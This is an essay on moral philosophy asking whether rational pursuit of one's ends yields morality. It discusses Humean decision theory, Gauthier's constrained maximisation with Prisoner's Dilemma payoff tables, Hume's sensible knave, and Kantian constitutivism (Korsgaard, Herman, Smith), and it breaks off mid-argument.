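If we reverse every preference the tormentor has and keep every indifference, we get a benefactor who wants as few victims as possible. Her preferences satisfy each axiom if his do.

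- Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. The tormentor can compare every pair, so the benefactor can too, with the opposite result.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C. The tormentor's order of ten, five, none becomes none, five, ten, which is still an order and not a circle.
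- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then she is indifferent between B and some gamble on A and C. An even chance of ten or none matches five for the tormentor, and since reversal leaves indifference alone, it matches five for the benefactor.
- Independence: the agent prefers A to B exactly when she prefers a gamble on A to the same gamble with B in its place. The tormentor prefers a 30 per cent chance of ten victims to a 30 per cent chance of five, with no victims otherwise. The benefactor reverses this preference along with her preference between ten and five, so the two still match.

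Her utilities are his subtracted from 1. The table adds a gamble to show how they would choose.

| Prospect | Tormentor | Benefactor |
|---|---|---|
| Ten victims | 1 | 0 |
| Five victims | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No victims | 0 | 1 |
| 60% chance of ten, 40% chance of none | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If each must choose between the gamble and five victims for certain, the tormentor gambles and the benefactor doesn't. Both choices satisfy the axioms. Reversing any set of preferences that satisfies the axioms produces another set that also satisfies them, so the benefactor can't be more rational than the tormentor by that standard. Philosophers have described other agents like the tormentor, such as Allan Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula, who aims at the suffering of others.

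The proof does not settle whether these axioms are the only requirements of rational preference. A substantive theorist may say that reason also requires us to prefer fewer victims, a requirement that the reversal would violate. To exclude that requirement, a Humean has to go back to the arguments of Hume or Williams.

The axioms may also be less neutral than they look. Suppose the tormentor prefers ten victims to five and five to none, but spares everyone when his only options are ten and none. His preferences seem to be circular. He says that sparing everyone when he could have had ten is a grand gesture, and so a different outcome from sparing them when he could have had five. If theorists accept every excuse like this, transitivity rules nothing out, but if they reject this one because the difference isn't worth caring about, they have judged what is worth caring about. The philosopher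 John Broome has raised this problem for Humeans who want to criticise preferences only for violating the axioms. The benefactor gains no advantage from it, since she could make matching excuses, but it does suggest that a Humean who uses the axioms to criticise people will have to make some judgement about their ends.

### Instrumental virtues

Humeans can admit that being good at pursuing ends takes more than obeying rules. Sergio Tenenbaum argues that it does in *Rational Powers in Action V* (2021). He imagines two cowards who set out to bring home the Holy Grail and learn that a killer rabbit guards the way. Sticker keeps the goal but spends his life advancing and running back. Shifter decides that she never needed the Grail and goes home. Sticker breaks the means-end rule, but Shifter doesn't, because she gives up the end and the means together. She could do this every time danger appeared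 without ever breaking the rule. Tenenbaum thinks she still falls short of ideal rationality, because instrumental rationality is a general capacity to pursue whatever ends one has, and her cowardice limits that capacity from within her own will.

He identifies another such virtue, which he calls practical judgement. Someone writing a novel can take today off without ruining the project, and the same is true tomorrow, but if she takes every day off there will be no novel, even though no single day's choice has to be irrational. An ideal agent would write on enough days, while most people need a policy such as 2,000 words a week. People who can't carry out their policies procrastinate, and those who can't depart from them miss good chances to take a day off, such as the one fine day in March.

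None of this need make anyone morally better. On Tenenbaum's conception of courage, a daring burglar is courageous, though his burglaries are not virtuous actions. Aristotelians disagree, and allow that a person shows courage only in pursuing good ends. A tormentor with these virtues would be steadier and more patient, and would hurt more people. Tenenbaum is not a Humean, since he says in *Rational Powers in Action I* that an ideally rational agent pursues a warranted conception of the good life. But a Humean can accept what he says about Shifter without accepting this claim about ideal rationality. Hume himself praised "strength of mind", by which he meant that a person's calm passions prevail over the violent ones.

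### Why take the means to your ends?

Humeans hold that no requirement binds people apart from what they want. They must then explain why people are required to take the means to what they want, since this means-end rule applies to everyone, whatever their desires. Critics such as Jean Hampton and Christine Korsgaard argue that anyone who accepts the rule has accepted one requirement of pure reason, and has no principled ground for ruling out moral ones.

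It doesn't help to say that people also want to take the means to their ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this reply to a story by Lewis Carroll, in which a tortoise accepts an argument's premises but won't draw the conclusion, however many premises Achilles adds. Someone who doesn't act on the ends she has won't act on an additional one. James Dreier infers that instrumental rationality has a special status, because nobody can give practical reasons to a person who lacks it. He concludes that all reasons are ultimately instrumental. But even if people can't respond to reasons unless they can connect means with ends, it doesn't follow that all their reasons depend on their desires.

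Finlay, in *Against All Reason*, goes further and denies that reason requires us to take the means to our ends. On his view, a genuine command of reason must be possible to violate, since a rule that nobody can break doesn't guide anyone, and it must be evidently reasonable to expect people to comply with it. He argues that no version of the means-end rule passes both tests.

The rule might require people either to take the necessary means to whatever they desire or to stop desiring it. People can break this rule, but it is unreasonable. A woman who values world peace, and believes that the only way to get it is to slaughter half of humanity, should not have to stop valuing peace. Finlay therefore replaces desire with intention, so that people must either intend what they believe is the necessary means or stop intending the end. This version is unobjectionable, but Finlay thinks that nobody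 could break it.

Finlay reasons that to intend an end is to intend to act so as to bring it about, which already includes doing whatever is necessary. But people don't intend everything they know they are doing. A man who switches on a light to avoid treading on a kitten may know that he will startle the fish, without intending to. Still, an intention steers a person's deliberation towards a target. As long as the man believes that the light will let him see the kitten, his efforts to see it will steer him towards switching on the light, and on Finlay's view that is what it means to intend to switch it on.

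The familiar examples of irrationality then need a new description. A smoker who has resolved to quit can have one more cigarette and still quit tomorrow, so this cigarette doesn't conflict with his end. If he had resolved never to smoke again from this minute and lights up anyway, Finlay says that he has dropped the resolution, however much he still wishes he could keep it. Likewise, the woman in Korsgaard's example, who means to conquer her fear of roller coasters but walks away in terror, is no longer resolved to ride. We can still call such people irrational in the everyday sense that a passing urge has defeated their stable desires, as when an enraged footballer commits a foul that costs his team the match. We can also still say what someone ought to do, but always relative to some end. A viewer of a crime documentary can say that the murderer should have used a gun, and mean only that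 it would have served his purpose.

This reply is consistent, and it answers Korsgaard and Hampton directly, because a Humean who accepts no command of reason can't be accused of accepting just one. It may also be closer to Hume, who said that actions, like passions, are never contrary to reason. But it has trouble with Broome's example of a man in a burning hotel who intends to live and knows that the window is his only escape, yet sits on the sill singing happily until the flames reach him. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses the case against Hume, since the man believes nothing false, but it is equally hard for Finlay, who has to say that the man no longer intends to live. That may be true, but if every failure to take a necessary means counts as proof that the intention has gone, no example could count against the theory. Tenenbaum's Sticker, too, would have given up the Grail each time he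 ran, which makes him hard to distinguish from Shifter.

Finlay's argument is also limited to necessary means. He concedes that choosing a worse means over a better one for no good reason may be irrational, and says he would extend his argument to such choices, but he doesn't do so in the paper. The decision theorist's axioms raise a similar difficulty. People do have circular preferences, so a Humean can't explain transitivity away as a rule that nobody could break. A Humean who fully accepts Finlay's argument can still say that the poisoner's hatred violates no requirement of reason, but only because nothing anyone intends or does violates one. She has to give up a claim that made the Humean view attractive, that the poisoner meets a standard of practical reason which a muddled killer fails.

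A reply that concedes less treats means-end coherence as a sign that an agent is functioning well. The philosopher Joseph Raz has defended the view that a person who intends an end but not the means is functioning badly as an agent, much as someone with blurred vision is seeing badly. It doesn't follow that she ought to take the means. The poisoner who forgets to buy the poison then shows a real defect, but we needn't want her to correct it by buying the poison. Critics object that people who notice their own incoherence feel pressure to change something, which a mere description of their condition doesn't explain. A Humean who accepts this view must also explain why functioning well as an agent includes taking the means to one's ends but doesn't include having decent ones.

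## The view that self-interested reasoning leads to moral conduct

If the Humean view is right, nobody can show that the poisoner is irrational without appealing to something she already wants. Contractarians accept this requirement and think they can usually meet it. They derive moral rules from what people could agree on for mutual advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the contractarian Jan Narveson, who says that we have two motives for accepting morality: other people can prey on us, and all of us can gain by cooperating. These motives aren't limited to selfish people, since someone who lives to protect a forest or ruin a rival also needs safety and allies.

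### Hobbes and the Foole

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argues with a man he calls the Foole, who denies that there is justice. The Foole admits that people make covenants and that breaking them is called injustice. But he asks whether, fear of God aside, injustice might sometimes agree with the reason that "dictateth to every man his own good".

Hobbes limits the question of whether it is rational to keep a covenant to cases where the other party has already performed, or where some power can make him perform. Suppose a farmer spends Monday helping his neighbour bring in a harvest, and the neighbour has promised to help him on Tuesday. By Tuesday the neighbour's grain is safe in the barn, and the question is whether he still has a self-interested reason to help the farmer.

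Hobbes answers that a lucky result doesn't make a reckless choice reasonable, because we have to judge a choice by what the person making it could foresee. He argues that nobody can defend himself without allies. A man who thinks it reasonable to cheat his allies can join or stay with them only if they misjudge him, and he can't sensibly rely on their mistakes for his safety.

Hobbes's argument works well against a man who announces his opinions, as Hobbes's covenant-breaker does, but less well against a neighbour who says nothing and has a plausible excuse, such as a bad back. If the neighbour could foresee that he would almost certainly get away with staying at home, and that discovery wouldn't ruin him, Hobbes's own standard seems to favour doing so.

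### Gauthier's conditional cooperators

David Gauthier at first thought that the Foole could not be answered. In 1967 he wrote that considerations of advantage could never justify accepting a real disadvantage, so nobody could have a non-moral reason to be moral. He withdrew this claim in a lecture at Stanford. In *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier (1983) argues that even an egoist has such a reason, and he developed the argument at length in *Morals by agreement* (1986). By an egoist he means anyone who tries to get as much as possible of whatever they value, which need not be their own happiness.

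The argument starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two people must each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 3 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. Someone who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, since 5 is better than 3 and 1 is better than 0. So two people who each do the best they can for themselves get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had cooperated.

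Gauthier thinks this pattern is common, and gives an example with ten people and a public good. Each person can buy a unit of the good for $5, and each unit is worth $1 to every person in the group. If everyone buys one, each ends up $5 better off. But whatever the others do, each person gets back only $1 of the $5 he spends, so he is $4 better off not buying, and ten egoists will therefore buy nothing.

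Gauthier warns against concluding too quickly that egoism defeats itself. An egoist who does badly can fairly reply that he made his best choice given what the others were going to do, and that he did badly because of *their* choices. To show that his egoism defeats itself, a critic has to show that the egoist himself would have done better as a different kind of person, not just that everyone would have done better if everyone had been different.

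Gauthier answers that a person's way of choosing affects what opportunities he gets. A conditional cooperator cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. If people can tell what others are like, other conditional cooperators will cooperate with her but not with the egoist. The egoist gains more from any given opportunity, but he gets worse opportunities. The argument doesn't depend on reputation. Gauthier says it would apply even to someone who knew she would face only one such situation in her life, provided that the people involved could tell what the others were like. The 1986 book calls the conditional cooperator a constrained maximiser and the egoist a straightforward maximiser.

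Sobel (2020), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, examines how Gauthier compares straightforward and constrained maximisers when everyone is completely transparent. On one argument, if we hold fixed how likely other people are to cooperate, the straightforward maximiser always does at least as well as the constrained one. Gauthier rejects this argument because transparent people would not treat the two in the same way. Once we let their behaviour depend on what they see, the constrained maximiser does better.

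### When the disposition pays

Real people are what Gauthier calls translucent, neither transparent nor completely opaque. Whether cooperation is in their interest then depends on how well they read each other and how many of them are cooperators. To work this out for the payoffs above, let r be the share of conditional cooperators in the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a defector exploits one of them. In every other encounter both people defect.

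When a conditional cooperator meets another, she gets 3 with chance p and otherwise 1, which averages 1 + 2p. When she meets a defector she gets 0 with chance q and otherwise 1, which averages 1 − q. A defector gets 5 from a cooperator with chance q and otherwise 1, an average of 1 + 4q, and he always gets 1 from another defector. Weighting these by how often each meeting happens gives:

- Conditional cooperator: r(1 + 2p) + (1 − r)(1 − q) = 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q
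- Defector: r(1 + 4q) + (1 − r) = 1 + 4rq

The cooperator therefore does better when 2rp is greater than 4rq + (1 − r)q. Dividing both sides by 2rq gives the condition:

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r)

The right-hand side includes a 2 because a successful exploiter gains 4 over mutual defection, twice the successful cooperator's gain of 2. The rest reflects the risk of meeting a defector, which rises as cooperators become rarer. The table gives the threshold for several populations, and the average payoffs if p is 0.8 and q is 0.2 (p/q = 4).

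| Share of cooperators (r) | p/q must exceed | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.06 | 2.42 | 1.72 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.70 | 1.40 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.1 | 6.5 | 0.98 | 1.08 |

With these chances of recognition, the disposition is in a person's interest if more than a fifth of the population already has it. Below a fifth, people do better as defectors, including those who now cooperate. The argument therefore gives someone who grows up among swindlers no reason to be honest when no one else is.

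Gauthier accepts that the actual advantage depends on these facts and says that only the potential advantage follows from the logic of the situation. He expects cooperators to get better at recognising each other because they have so much to gain from it. But defectors also have plenty to gain from getting better at hiding what they are, so it isn't obvious that p/q would rise.

A less visible assumption is that r stays the same while one person decides. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, also allows for accidental exploitation and for limits on how translucent people can be. He concludes that Gauthier's case holds only for a single actor who joins a population of rule-followers, not for a population of rational actors. This is awkward for Gauthier because he criticises John Rawls for basing justice on choices in a fixed environment rather than choices among people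 who are adapting to each other. Yet anyone who uses the table to choose a disposition is treating the rest of the population as fixed. If they are all choosing dispositions too, each person's best choice depends on what she expects the others to choose. They might all settle on cooperation or all on defection, and they can't work out from the calculation which to expect.

### Is it rational to act on a useful disposition?

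Even if the disposition benefits the person who has it, the acts it produces may not. Suppose that the neighbour really was a conditional cooperator on Monday, and that the farmer helped him because he could see this. That night the neighbour learns that he has to leave the district for good. He has already received the full benefit of being trustworthy, and helping the farmer on Tuesday will take him a day's work.

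According to MacIntosh in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier needs to show that it is rational to acquire the disposition because of what it brings, and that once someone has it, it is rational to behave morally towards others who have it. Many critics accept the first claim and reject the second. Derek Parfit described a robber who enters a man's house and threatens to hurt the man's children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer work on him. It was rational to take the drug, but the crazy things he does afterwards are still irrational.

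Gauthier accepts that Tuesday's work brings no hidden benefit. In the lecture he says that becoming a cooperator is "the egoist's last act as an egoist", and that from then on she accepts real disadvantages. In the book he argues that we should judge dispositions first, and count a choice as rational if it expresses a rational disposition. But Parfit's case seems to meet the same test. The drugged man benefits because the robber can see what he is like, just as the neighbour benefited because the farmer could. Gauthier would have to say that the man's ravings are rational, or find a difference between the two cases.

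Plans might distinguish the neighbour's case from the drugged man's. Wallace and Kiesewetter point out that rational people often treat their earlier intentions as fixed when they deliberate, and don't try to maximise afresh at every moment. A neighbour who decided on Sunday to exchange a day's work for a day's work may not need to reopen the question on Tuesday, whereas the drugged man isn't carrying out a plan. But people treat their plans as fixed only until something important changes, and the neighbour can say that leaving the district is an important change.

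Gauthier later gave up the attempt to justify cooperation through maximising. In *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013), he argues that agents who interact rationally carry out an agreed outcome rather than each choosing their best reply to the others. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. When two defectors get 1 each, the outcome is not Pareto-optimal, because both could have had 3. A review of *Rational Deliberation*, a collection of his writings, quotes his view that the orthodox maximising theory is "mistaken" and that a theory of optimality and cooperation should replace it.

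On this view the neighbour should help on Tuesday because that is his part of the arrangement, and no step from dispositions to acts is necessary. The theory is still formal, since it takes people's ends as given. But it no longer shows the Foole that his own idea of reason leads to justice. He thinks reason serves his own good, and Gauthier now tells him that it also requires something else. Humeans would want an argument for that, much as they would for a Kantian principle.

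### The sensible knave

Hume was less confident than Hobbes that a cheat must be miscalculating. In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines a "sensible knave" who agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule. The knave nearly always follows the rule, but breaks it when he can add a good deal to his fortune without noticeably harming society. Hume admits that it will be hard to find an answer that satisfies anyone who thinks this reasoning needs one.

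The knave is harder to deal with than an ordinary defector, because he shares most of an honest person's habits. Gauthier's argument still applies to him to some extent. If other people can see that he would cheat when it was safe, they have a reason to keep him out of arrangements in which cheating would be safe, even if he has never cheated anyone. He therefore needs to hide his character, which may be harder than hiding a theft.

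Deceiving cooperators may not be hard enough to make cooperation in everyone's interest. In the population where half the people are conditional cooperators, with p at 0.8 and q at 0.2 for ordinary defectors, a cooperator averages 1.7. One very good liar who could deceive cooperators as often as they recognise each other would have a q of 0.8 and average 1 + 4 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 2.6. Anyone whose p and q are equal does better by defecting, whatever the share of cooperators, because the threshold for p/q never falls below 2.

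Gauthier grants that pretence can sometimes be the rational policy. He claims only that nobody can show it always is, since other people may be too hard to fool or the strain of pretending may be too great. The reply is sensible, and most people are probably worse liars than they think. But it makes the case for honesty depend on a person's talents. A gifted liar with steady nerves has less reason to be honest than a clumsy one, and he makes no mistake in reasoning if he cheats.

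Hume replies that knaves tend to grow careless and get caught, and that even a successful knave gives up peace of mind and a clear view of his own conduct in exchange for "worthless toys and gewgaws". The second point appeals to people who already value integrity. Hume acknowledges this when he says that a man whose heart doesn't rebel against the knave's maxims has lost a considerable motive to virtue. That remark identifies what the knave lacks, but it couldn't serve as a premise in an argument to persuade him.

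### People too weak to bargain with

The argument also assumes that each side has something to gain from cooperating with the other. Suppose a landowner can earn 3 by trading with nearby villagers and 4 by forcing them to work for him. They can't resist, and nobody else cares. He isn't in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because mutual cooperation would leave him worse off than force does. Even if he could tell perfectly that the villagers would keep their word, this wouldn't give him a self-interested reason to trade with them instead.

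Hume considered creatures that are rational but so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. He thought the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but we would not, strictly speaking, owe them justice. Discussing this passage in a chapter of Bloomfield's collection *Morality and Self-Interest* (2008), Christopher Morris points out that on this view of justice, unloved orphans, the infirm and the unproductive might have no protection except other people's kindness. He adds a case of immensely profitable caste slavery in which the owners feel compassion only for their own kind. The slaves would gain from cooperation on fair terms, but the owners would lose.

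The difficulty arises even for people who aren't selfish. Morris describes a man who is brave, generous and loyal to his friends, and kind to animals, and who would be horrified to own a slave. He may still see no reason not to invest in foreign companies that use prison labour, especially if the profits help him build an orphanage. He cares about many people, but not about these prisoners, and he doesn't need their goodwill.

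Gauthier offers some protection against unequal bargaining power. In his lecture he says that the terms of cooperation are those that ideally rational people would agree to before any society existed, when each had only natural assets to bargain with. A landowner therefore couldn't use his estate or his armed men to get better terms. In his book Gauthier also rules out bargaining from gains made by worsening another person's position. He measures each party's concession as a fraction of what she could have hoped to gain, and says that a fair agreement keeps the largest concession as small as possible. If two people could earn an extra £100 together, and either could in principle have claimed all of it, they would take £50 each.

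These rules make the bargain much fairer, but they don't explain why the landowner should care about it. Unlike the neighbour, who had made a promise, the landowner has never agreed to anything, and the argument gives him no reason to behave as though he had unless doing so brings him the benefits of cooperation. People also have unequal natural assets. Gauthier accepts in the book that animals and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage. He was willing to revise common opinion, and in the lecture he says that traditional morality may be no more than a "ragbag" of views.

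Morris once accepted this restriction too, but came to think it was not credible. He now holds that justice protects virtually everyone, and that people sometimes lack the right kind of reason to be just. So slavery would be unjust in his example, even if the owners had no such reason to free anyone. This seems a better account of justice than one on which profitable slavery wrongs nobody. But accepting it means giving up the claim that every rational person has a reason to be just, which is what the Foole wanted proved.

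### Reliable conduct and virtue

Where the argument works, it gives people a reason to be more dependable than Kant's merchant, who is honest only while honesty is good for business. A constrained maximiser keeps an agreement with another cooperator even when she would gain by cheating.

Her motives may still be no better than his. She has a settled disposition to act fairly, but virtue also requires caring about fairness for its own sake, and she adopted the disposition to get more of whatever she already wanted, which could be anything. Members of a criminal gang might be scrupulous with each other for the same reason, and so might the poisoner. If the poisoner wants protection from other people, and they can tell who is willing to kill, she may have a strong reason to become someone who isn't. But the reason would concern her own safety, not her brother-in-law's life, and it would disappear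 if she wanted him dead more than she wanted to be safe.

A person who acts morally out of self-interest might change over time. John Stuart Mill observed in *Utilitarianism* that people first want money for what it buys, and often end up wanting it for itself. He thought virtue could become part of a person's happiness in the same way. Gauthier hoped for something similar in *Morals by agreement*, where he suggests that people who take part in fair and rewarding joint activities come to care about the activities and about each other. A woman who joined an orchestra to improve her career might, ten years later, refuse a better job because it would let the others down. She would then have some real virtue, and her original motive doesn't seem to matter.

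This change happens through habit, company and affection, not through reasoning about means. Someone with a different psychology could follow the same reasoning, play in the same orchestra and never come to care about fairness. Prudence can at most give her a reason to put herself where the change is likely to happen, perhaps because people who really care about fairness are easier to trust than people trying to look as if they do.

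A prudent person also has a reason to stop the change from going too far. If she valued fairness for its own sake, she would extend it to people who could do nothing for her in return. She would pay the villagers properly when she could have forced them to work, and would be poorer for it. If she could choose exactly how much to care, it would be in her interest to care about fairness only towards people who were useful to her.

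## The Kantian view that agency itself commits us to morality

Self-interest gives the landowner no reason to be fair to villagers who can't resist him, and the poisoner no reason to spare a man she has no use for. Kantians look for a reason that holds regardless of what a person wants or how weak her victim is. They hope to find it in the fact that the poisoner acts at all, which she can't disown.

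This strategy is constitutivism, the view that moral requirements follow from what it is to be an agent. Constitutivists start from something everyone does in acting, such as treating some ends as worth pursuing. They argue that anyone who does this is answerable to a standard, much as anyone who asserts something is answerable to the truth. They then argue that the standard for action has moral content. They can't assume a list of goods, because the poisoner would deny that her brother-in-law's life belongs on it. So they need a starting point that she can't reject but that still implies she shouldn't kill him.

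In his 2018 lecture *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, Michael Smith explains why it would matter if Kantians could show that agency commits us to morality. We blame adults who harm people, and excuse them only if they couldn't understand that the harm was wrong or couldn't control themselves. We don't excuse them for not caring. Smith thinks this practice makes sense only if anyone can recognise and obey the prohibition on harm through reason alone. If moral prohibitions are supposed to have this kind of authority and Hume is right about reason, he says, we might have to conclude that there are no moral prohibitions.

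### A law without conditions

Kant asked what a command would have to contain to apply to every rational being. "You ought to exercise" applies only to people with a goal, such as health, that exercise serves. Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, argues that if we ought to promise sincerely only because God commands it, the rule binds only those who must obey God. A law that binds everyone can't get its authority from a further law in this way, so Kant concluded that it can only require us to act on principles that could themselves be laws for all rational beings.

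He also argued that this must be the law of a free will. People deciding what to do can't think of something outside them as settling the matter. But the will is a kind of cause, and causes work according to laws. If nothing outside the will can supply its law, only the unconditional law is left.

It is not clear that this law forbids the murder. On one common reading, a principle fails if acting on it works only when others in the same situation don't do the same. Borrowing money on a false promise fails, because nobody would lend if everyone short of money did it. The poisoner's principle is to kill people she hates when she can get away with it, and her powder works just as well if other people do the same. She may be unwilling to live in a world where anyone who hates her may poison her, but if she is reckless enough to accept one, the form of her principle gives her no reason to stop.

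Kant himself didn't expect skill in reasoning about means to lead to morality. Korsgaard quotes a footnote from his *Religion within the Limits of Reason*, where he says that the most rational being in the world might work out how to get the most of what it wanted without suspecting that there was a moral law. The poisoner could be such a being. Korsgaard thinks Kant was wrong to treat the means-end rule and the moral law so differently, because he misunderstood why the means-end rule binds anyone.

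### Why the means-end rule binds

Kant saw no mystery in the means-end rule. He said that anyone who wills an end wills the necessary means, and he seems to have thought that her desire for the end supplies the motive. Korsgaard replies that a desire for health may cause someone to want to exercise, but doesn't explain why she *ought* to. If she had a duty to stay healthy, she would have a reason to exercise even if she had no desire for health. Korsgaard's *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, builds on this point to argue that the means-end rule can't be the only requirement of practical reason.

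1. The means-end rule gives a person who wills an end a reason to take the means.
2. That reason can't come merely from the fact that she is pursuing the end. If her ends were whatever she happened to pursue, she could never break the rule, because each failure to take the means would show that she had a different end.
3. So to will an end, she must regard it as something she has reason to pursue.
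4. If she has no reason to pursue the end, she has no reason to take the means.
5. The means-end rule can't give her a reason to pursue a final end, because it applies only once she has one.
6. So the rule can bind her only if some other principle gives her reasons to pursue certain ends.

Korsgaard imagines a man called Howard who needs a course of injections to live past fifty and refuses because he is terrified of needles. If Howard's ends are whatever he acts on, he prefers avoiding needles to living longer and has made no mistake about means. To criticise him, we have to say that he has reason to want the longer life.

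The argument challenges Humeans who accept only the means-end rule. They could follow Finlay and give up the rule, or they could reject the first step and keep only the wide-scope version. On that version, the poisoner's intentions can be coherent even if she has no reason to kill, just as a person's beliefs can be consistent even if she has no evidence for them.

R. Jay Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, questions whether choosing an end involves endorsing it. People often choose ends they think are not worth choosing. A woman who believes that her affair is a mistake may still plan her meetings carefully. If she intends to meet her lover on Friday but doesn't intend to catch the only train that would get her there, she is incoherent, even though she thinks the meeting isn't worth having.

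Even if Korsgaard is right about the rule, the required ends might not be moral ones. Perhaps each person must care only about her own happiness. The poisoner may also sincerely think the murder is worth committing. To show that the poisoner is wrong, Korsgaard needs an argument about what anyone who thinks an end is worth pursuing must also value.

### From my humanity to anyone's

Korsgaard gives that argument in the lectures that became *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She asks "Why should I be moral?" on behalf of people from whom morality demands a great deal, sometimes their lives. She thinks they want an account of rightness that they can accept while remaining convinced that they should be moral, rather than proof that morality is in their interest. Her answer depends on what she calls humanity, the capacity to step back from one's impulses and decide which to act on.

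1. To act, a person must treat her ends as worth pursuing.
2. Because she can step back from any desire, the mere fact that she wants something doesn't settle whether to pursue it.
3. She settles it by appeal to some description under which she values herself, such as mother, chemist or loyal sister.
4. She could give up almost any of these identities, but if she gave up all of them she would have no reason to do anything.
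5. She needs some such identity because she is a reflective being who can't act without reasons, which is to say because of her humanity.
6. So in treating her ends as worth pursuing, she treats her own humanity as valuable.
7. The reasons that come from a person's humanity are public, so they are reasons for other people as well as for her.
8. So she must value humanity in anyone.

The argument is open to objection before it reaches other people. A firefighter can love his work, which depends on fires, without valuing fires. Korsgaard would answer that a person's humanity does more than make her ends possible, because her choosing an end as a reflective being is what gives it worth. A moral realist would reply that people often choose things because those things are already worth having. So the sixth step relies on a view about the source of value that the poisoner may reject.

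Even if she accepts that step, the argument shows only that she must value her own humanity. To show that she must also value her brother-in-law's, it needs the claim that reasons are public. Without that claim, she can consistently say that her humanity gives her reasons, that his gives him reasons, and that neither of them has to act on the other's. Similarly, two mothers can each love their own child best and agree that the other is doing nothing wrong. Korsgaard accepts that consistency alone can't take the argument from valuing one's own humanity to valuing other people's.

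Korsgaard supports the claim with Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that a language can't be private. She thinks that reasons, like meanings, can exist only if people can share them. If someone calls your name in the street, you can walk on, but you can't hear it as mere noise. She also imagines that you are tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. Korsgaard says you would not only dislike it but resent it, because you would think you had given your tormentor a reason to stop. She concludes that the stranger gives you the same kind of reason to stop.

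This argument may have some force against the poisoner. If she hates her brother-in-law for the way he has treated her, she probably thinks he had a reason to treat her better, and it is hard to say why she has no such reason in how she treats him now. But a colder poisoner could avoid the difficulty. If he tried to kill her, she would fight back as she would against a wolf, without thinking that he was ignoring a reason not to kill her.

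The comparison with language also seems to prove too little. In chess I can understand why my opponent should take my rook, and explain it to a spectator, without having any reason to help him do it. His reason is public in the sense that anyone can understand it, but Korsgaard needs public reasons to be ones that everyone has to act on.

G. A. Cohen objected to an earlier part of the argument with the case of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. The Mafioso can reflect on his impulses and endorse this identity, so it seems to give him obligations, including some to do terrible things. Korsgaard accepts that these obligations are in some sense real, but says that he also has a deeper obligation to give up the role, which he would discover if he reflected far enough. He would discover it only if his victims' humanity gives him reasons, so her answer is no stronger than the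 argument that reasons are public.

In her 2024 paper, Korsgaard says that Kant never proved the connection between governing oneself and being moral. He still had to show that the principles we ought to live by are those we would accept as laws for anyone in our circumstances. She refers readers to her book *Self-Constitution* for arguments that he could have done so. Jack Samuel reports in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism* that philosophers generally think the attempt to derive substantive morality from a thin conception of agency has failed. He thinks the real purpose of such Kantian theories is to explain why moral facts have a grip on us. That may be a better project, but it wouldn't show that the poisoner is irrational.

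### Kant's obligatory ends

Kant also argued that every rational agent must have certain ends, and named two: one's own perfection and other people's happiness. Barbara Herman's *Obligatory Ends* tries to derive them from the idea of willing correctly, without starting from the question of what a person must value.

Herman compares the will to a teacher's power to give grades, which exists for grading by merit. A teacher who takes bribes misuses that power, though he can sell grades only because he has it. On Herman's view, a person who chooses badly likewise misuses the will, whose own standard is to act for good reasons. A teacher can resign, but nobody who acts can give up having a will, so everyone who acts has the end of willing correctly.

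People who have that end need the means to it. They are prone to overlook facts and to treat themselves as special cases, so they have a duty of self-perfection, which requires them to develop knowledge, imagination and self-control and to avoid ways of living that dull them. Pleasure matters partly because people who have none find it hard to think clearly. But nobody has to go to the cinema *in order to* improve her reason, just as someone who has lunch with a friend respects other people's rights without going for that purpose.

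The argument for caring about other people's happiness begins with how much our own reasoning depends on them. We learn to think from other people, and we could hardly make sense of the human world if they didn't act for reasons. People's happiness also affects how well they reason, so anyone who cares about other people's rational abilities has to care about their happiness. Herman adds that a child who grows up cold or ruthless about other people's well-being may become unable to love, and so fail to become a complete person.

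These considerations give the poisoner good reason to have some people around her who think clearly and are fond of her. They don't obviously give her a reason to include her brother-in-law, since she may love her sister and have excellent colleagues. Herman grants that someone who sees other people as things to manipulate need not be any worse at dealing with actual things, though she will be incapable of some relationships. That is a real loss, but a person who hates one man can still have those relationships with others.

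Herman doesn't claim to convert such a person. She assumes we already know that morality requires us to attend to others, and suggests treating a person's indifference to morality more as a practical problem to prevent or correct than as a philosophical puzzle. Anyone who wants to use her argument against the poisoner faces a version of Hurka's dilemma. If willing correctly only requires avoiding errors and inconsistency, the poisoner may will correctly. If it also requires concern for everyone, the argument assumes what the poisoner denies.

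### Smith's ideal agent

Smith's argument is the most direct test of whether instrumental rationality leads to virtue, because it assumes little more than a formal theorist would accept. He defines an agent as something that can form beliefs from evidence and act to get what it wants. We can criticise any agent for doing either badly. Even a fish fails by its own standard when it swims to where there only seems to be food, and so does a man who smokes although he wants health above everything.

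This criticism does not apply to final ends. Smith agrees with Hume that reason does not determine, for example, whether we should want a certain flavour of ice cream. But he thinks the limits of Hume's view appear when we ask what a perfect agent would be like.

1. An agent is by nature something with the capacity to know the world and the capacity to realise its desires.
2. An ideal agent has and exercises both capacities as fully and as securely as possible, whatever she wants and whatever the world is like.
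3. Some desires set the two capacities against each other. If she wants to believe that grass is red, she can get what she wants or know what colour grass is, but not both.
4. It can't be mere luck that such a desire doesn't disable her. So an ideal agent must have a stronger desire not to interfere with her own knowledge.
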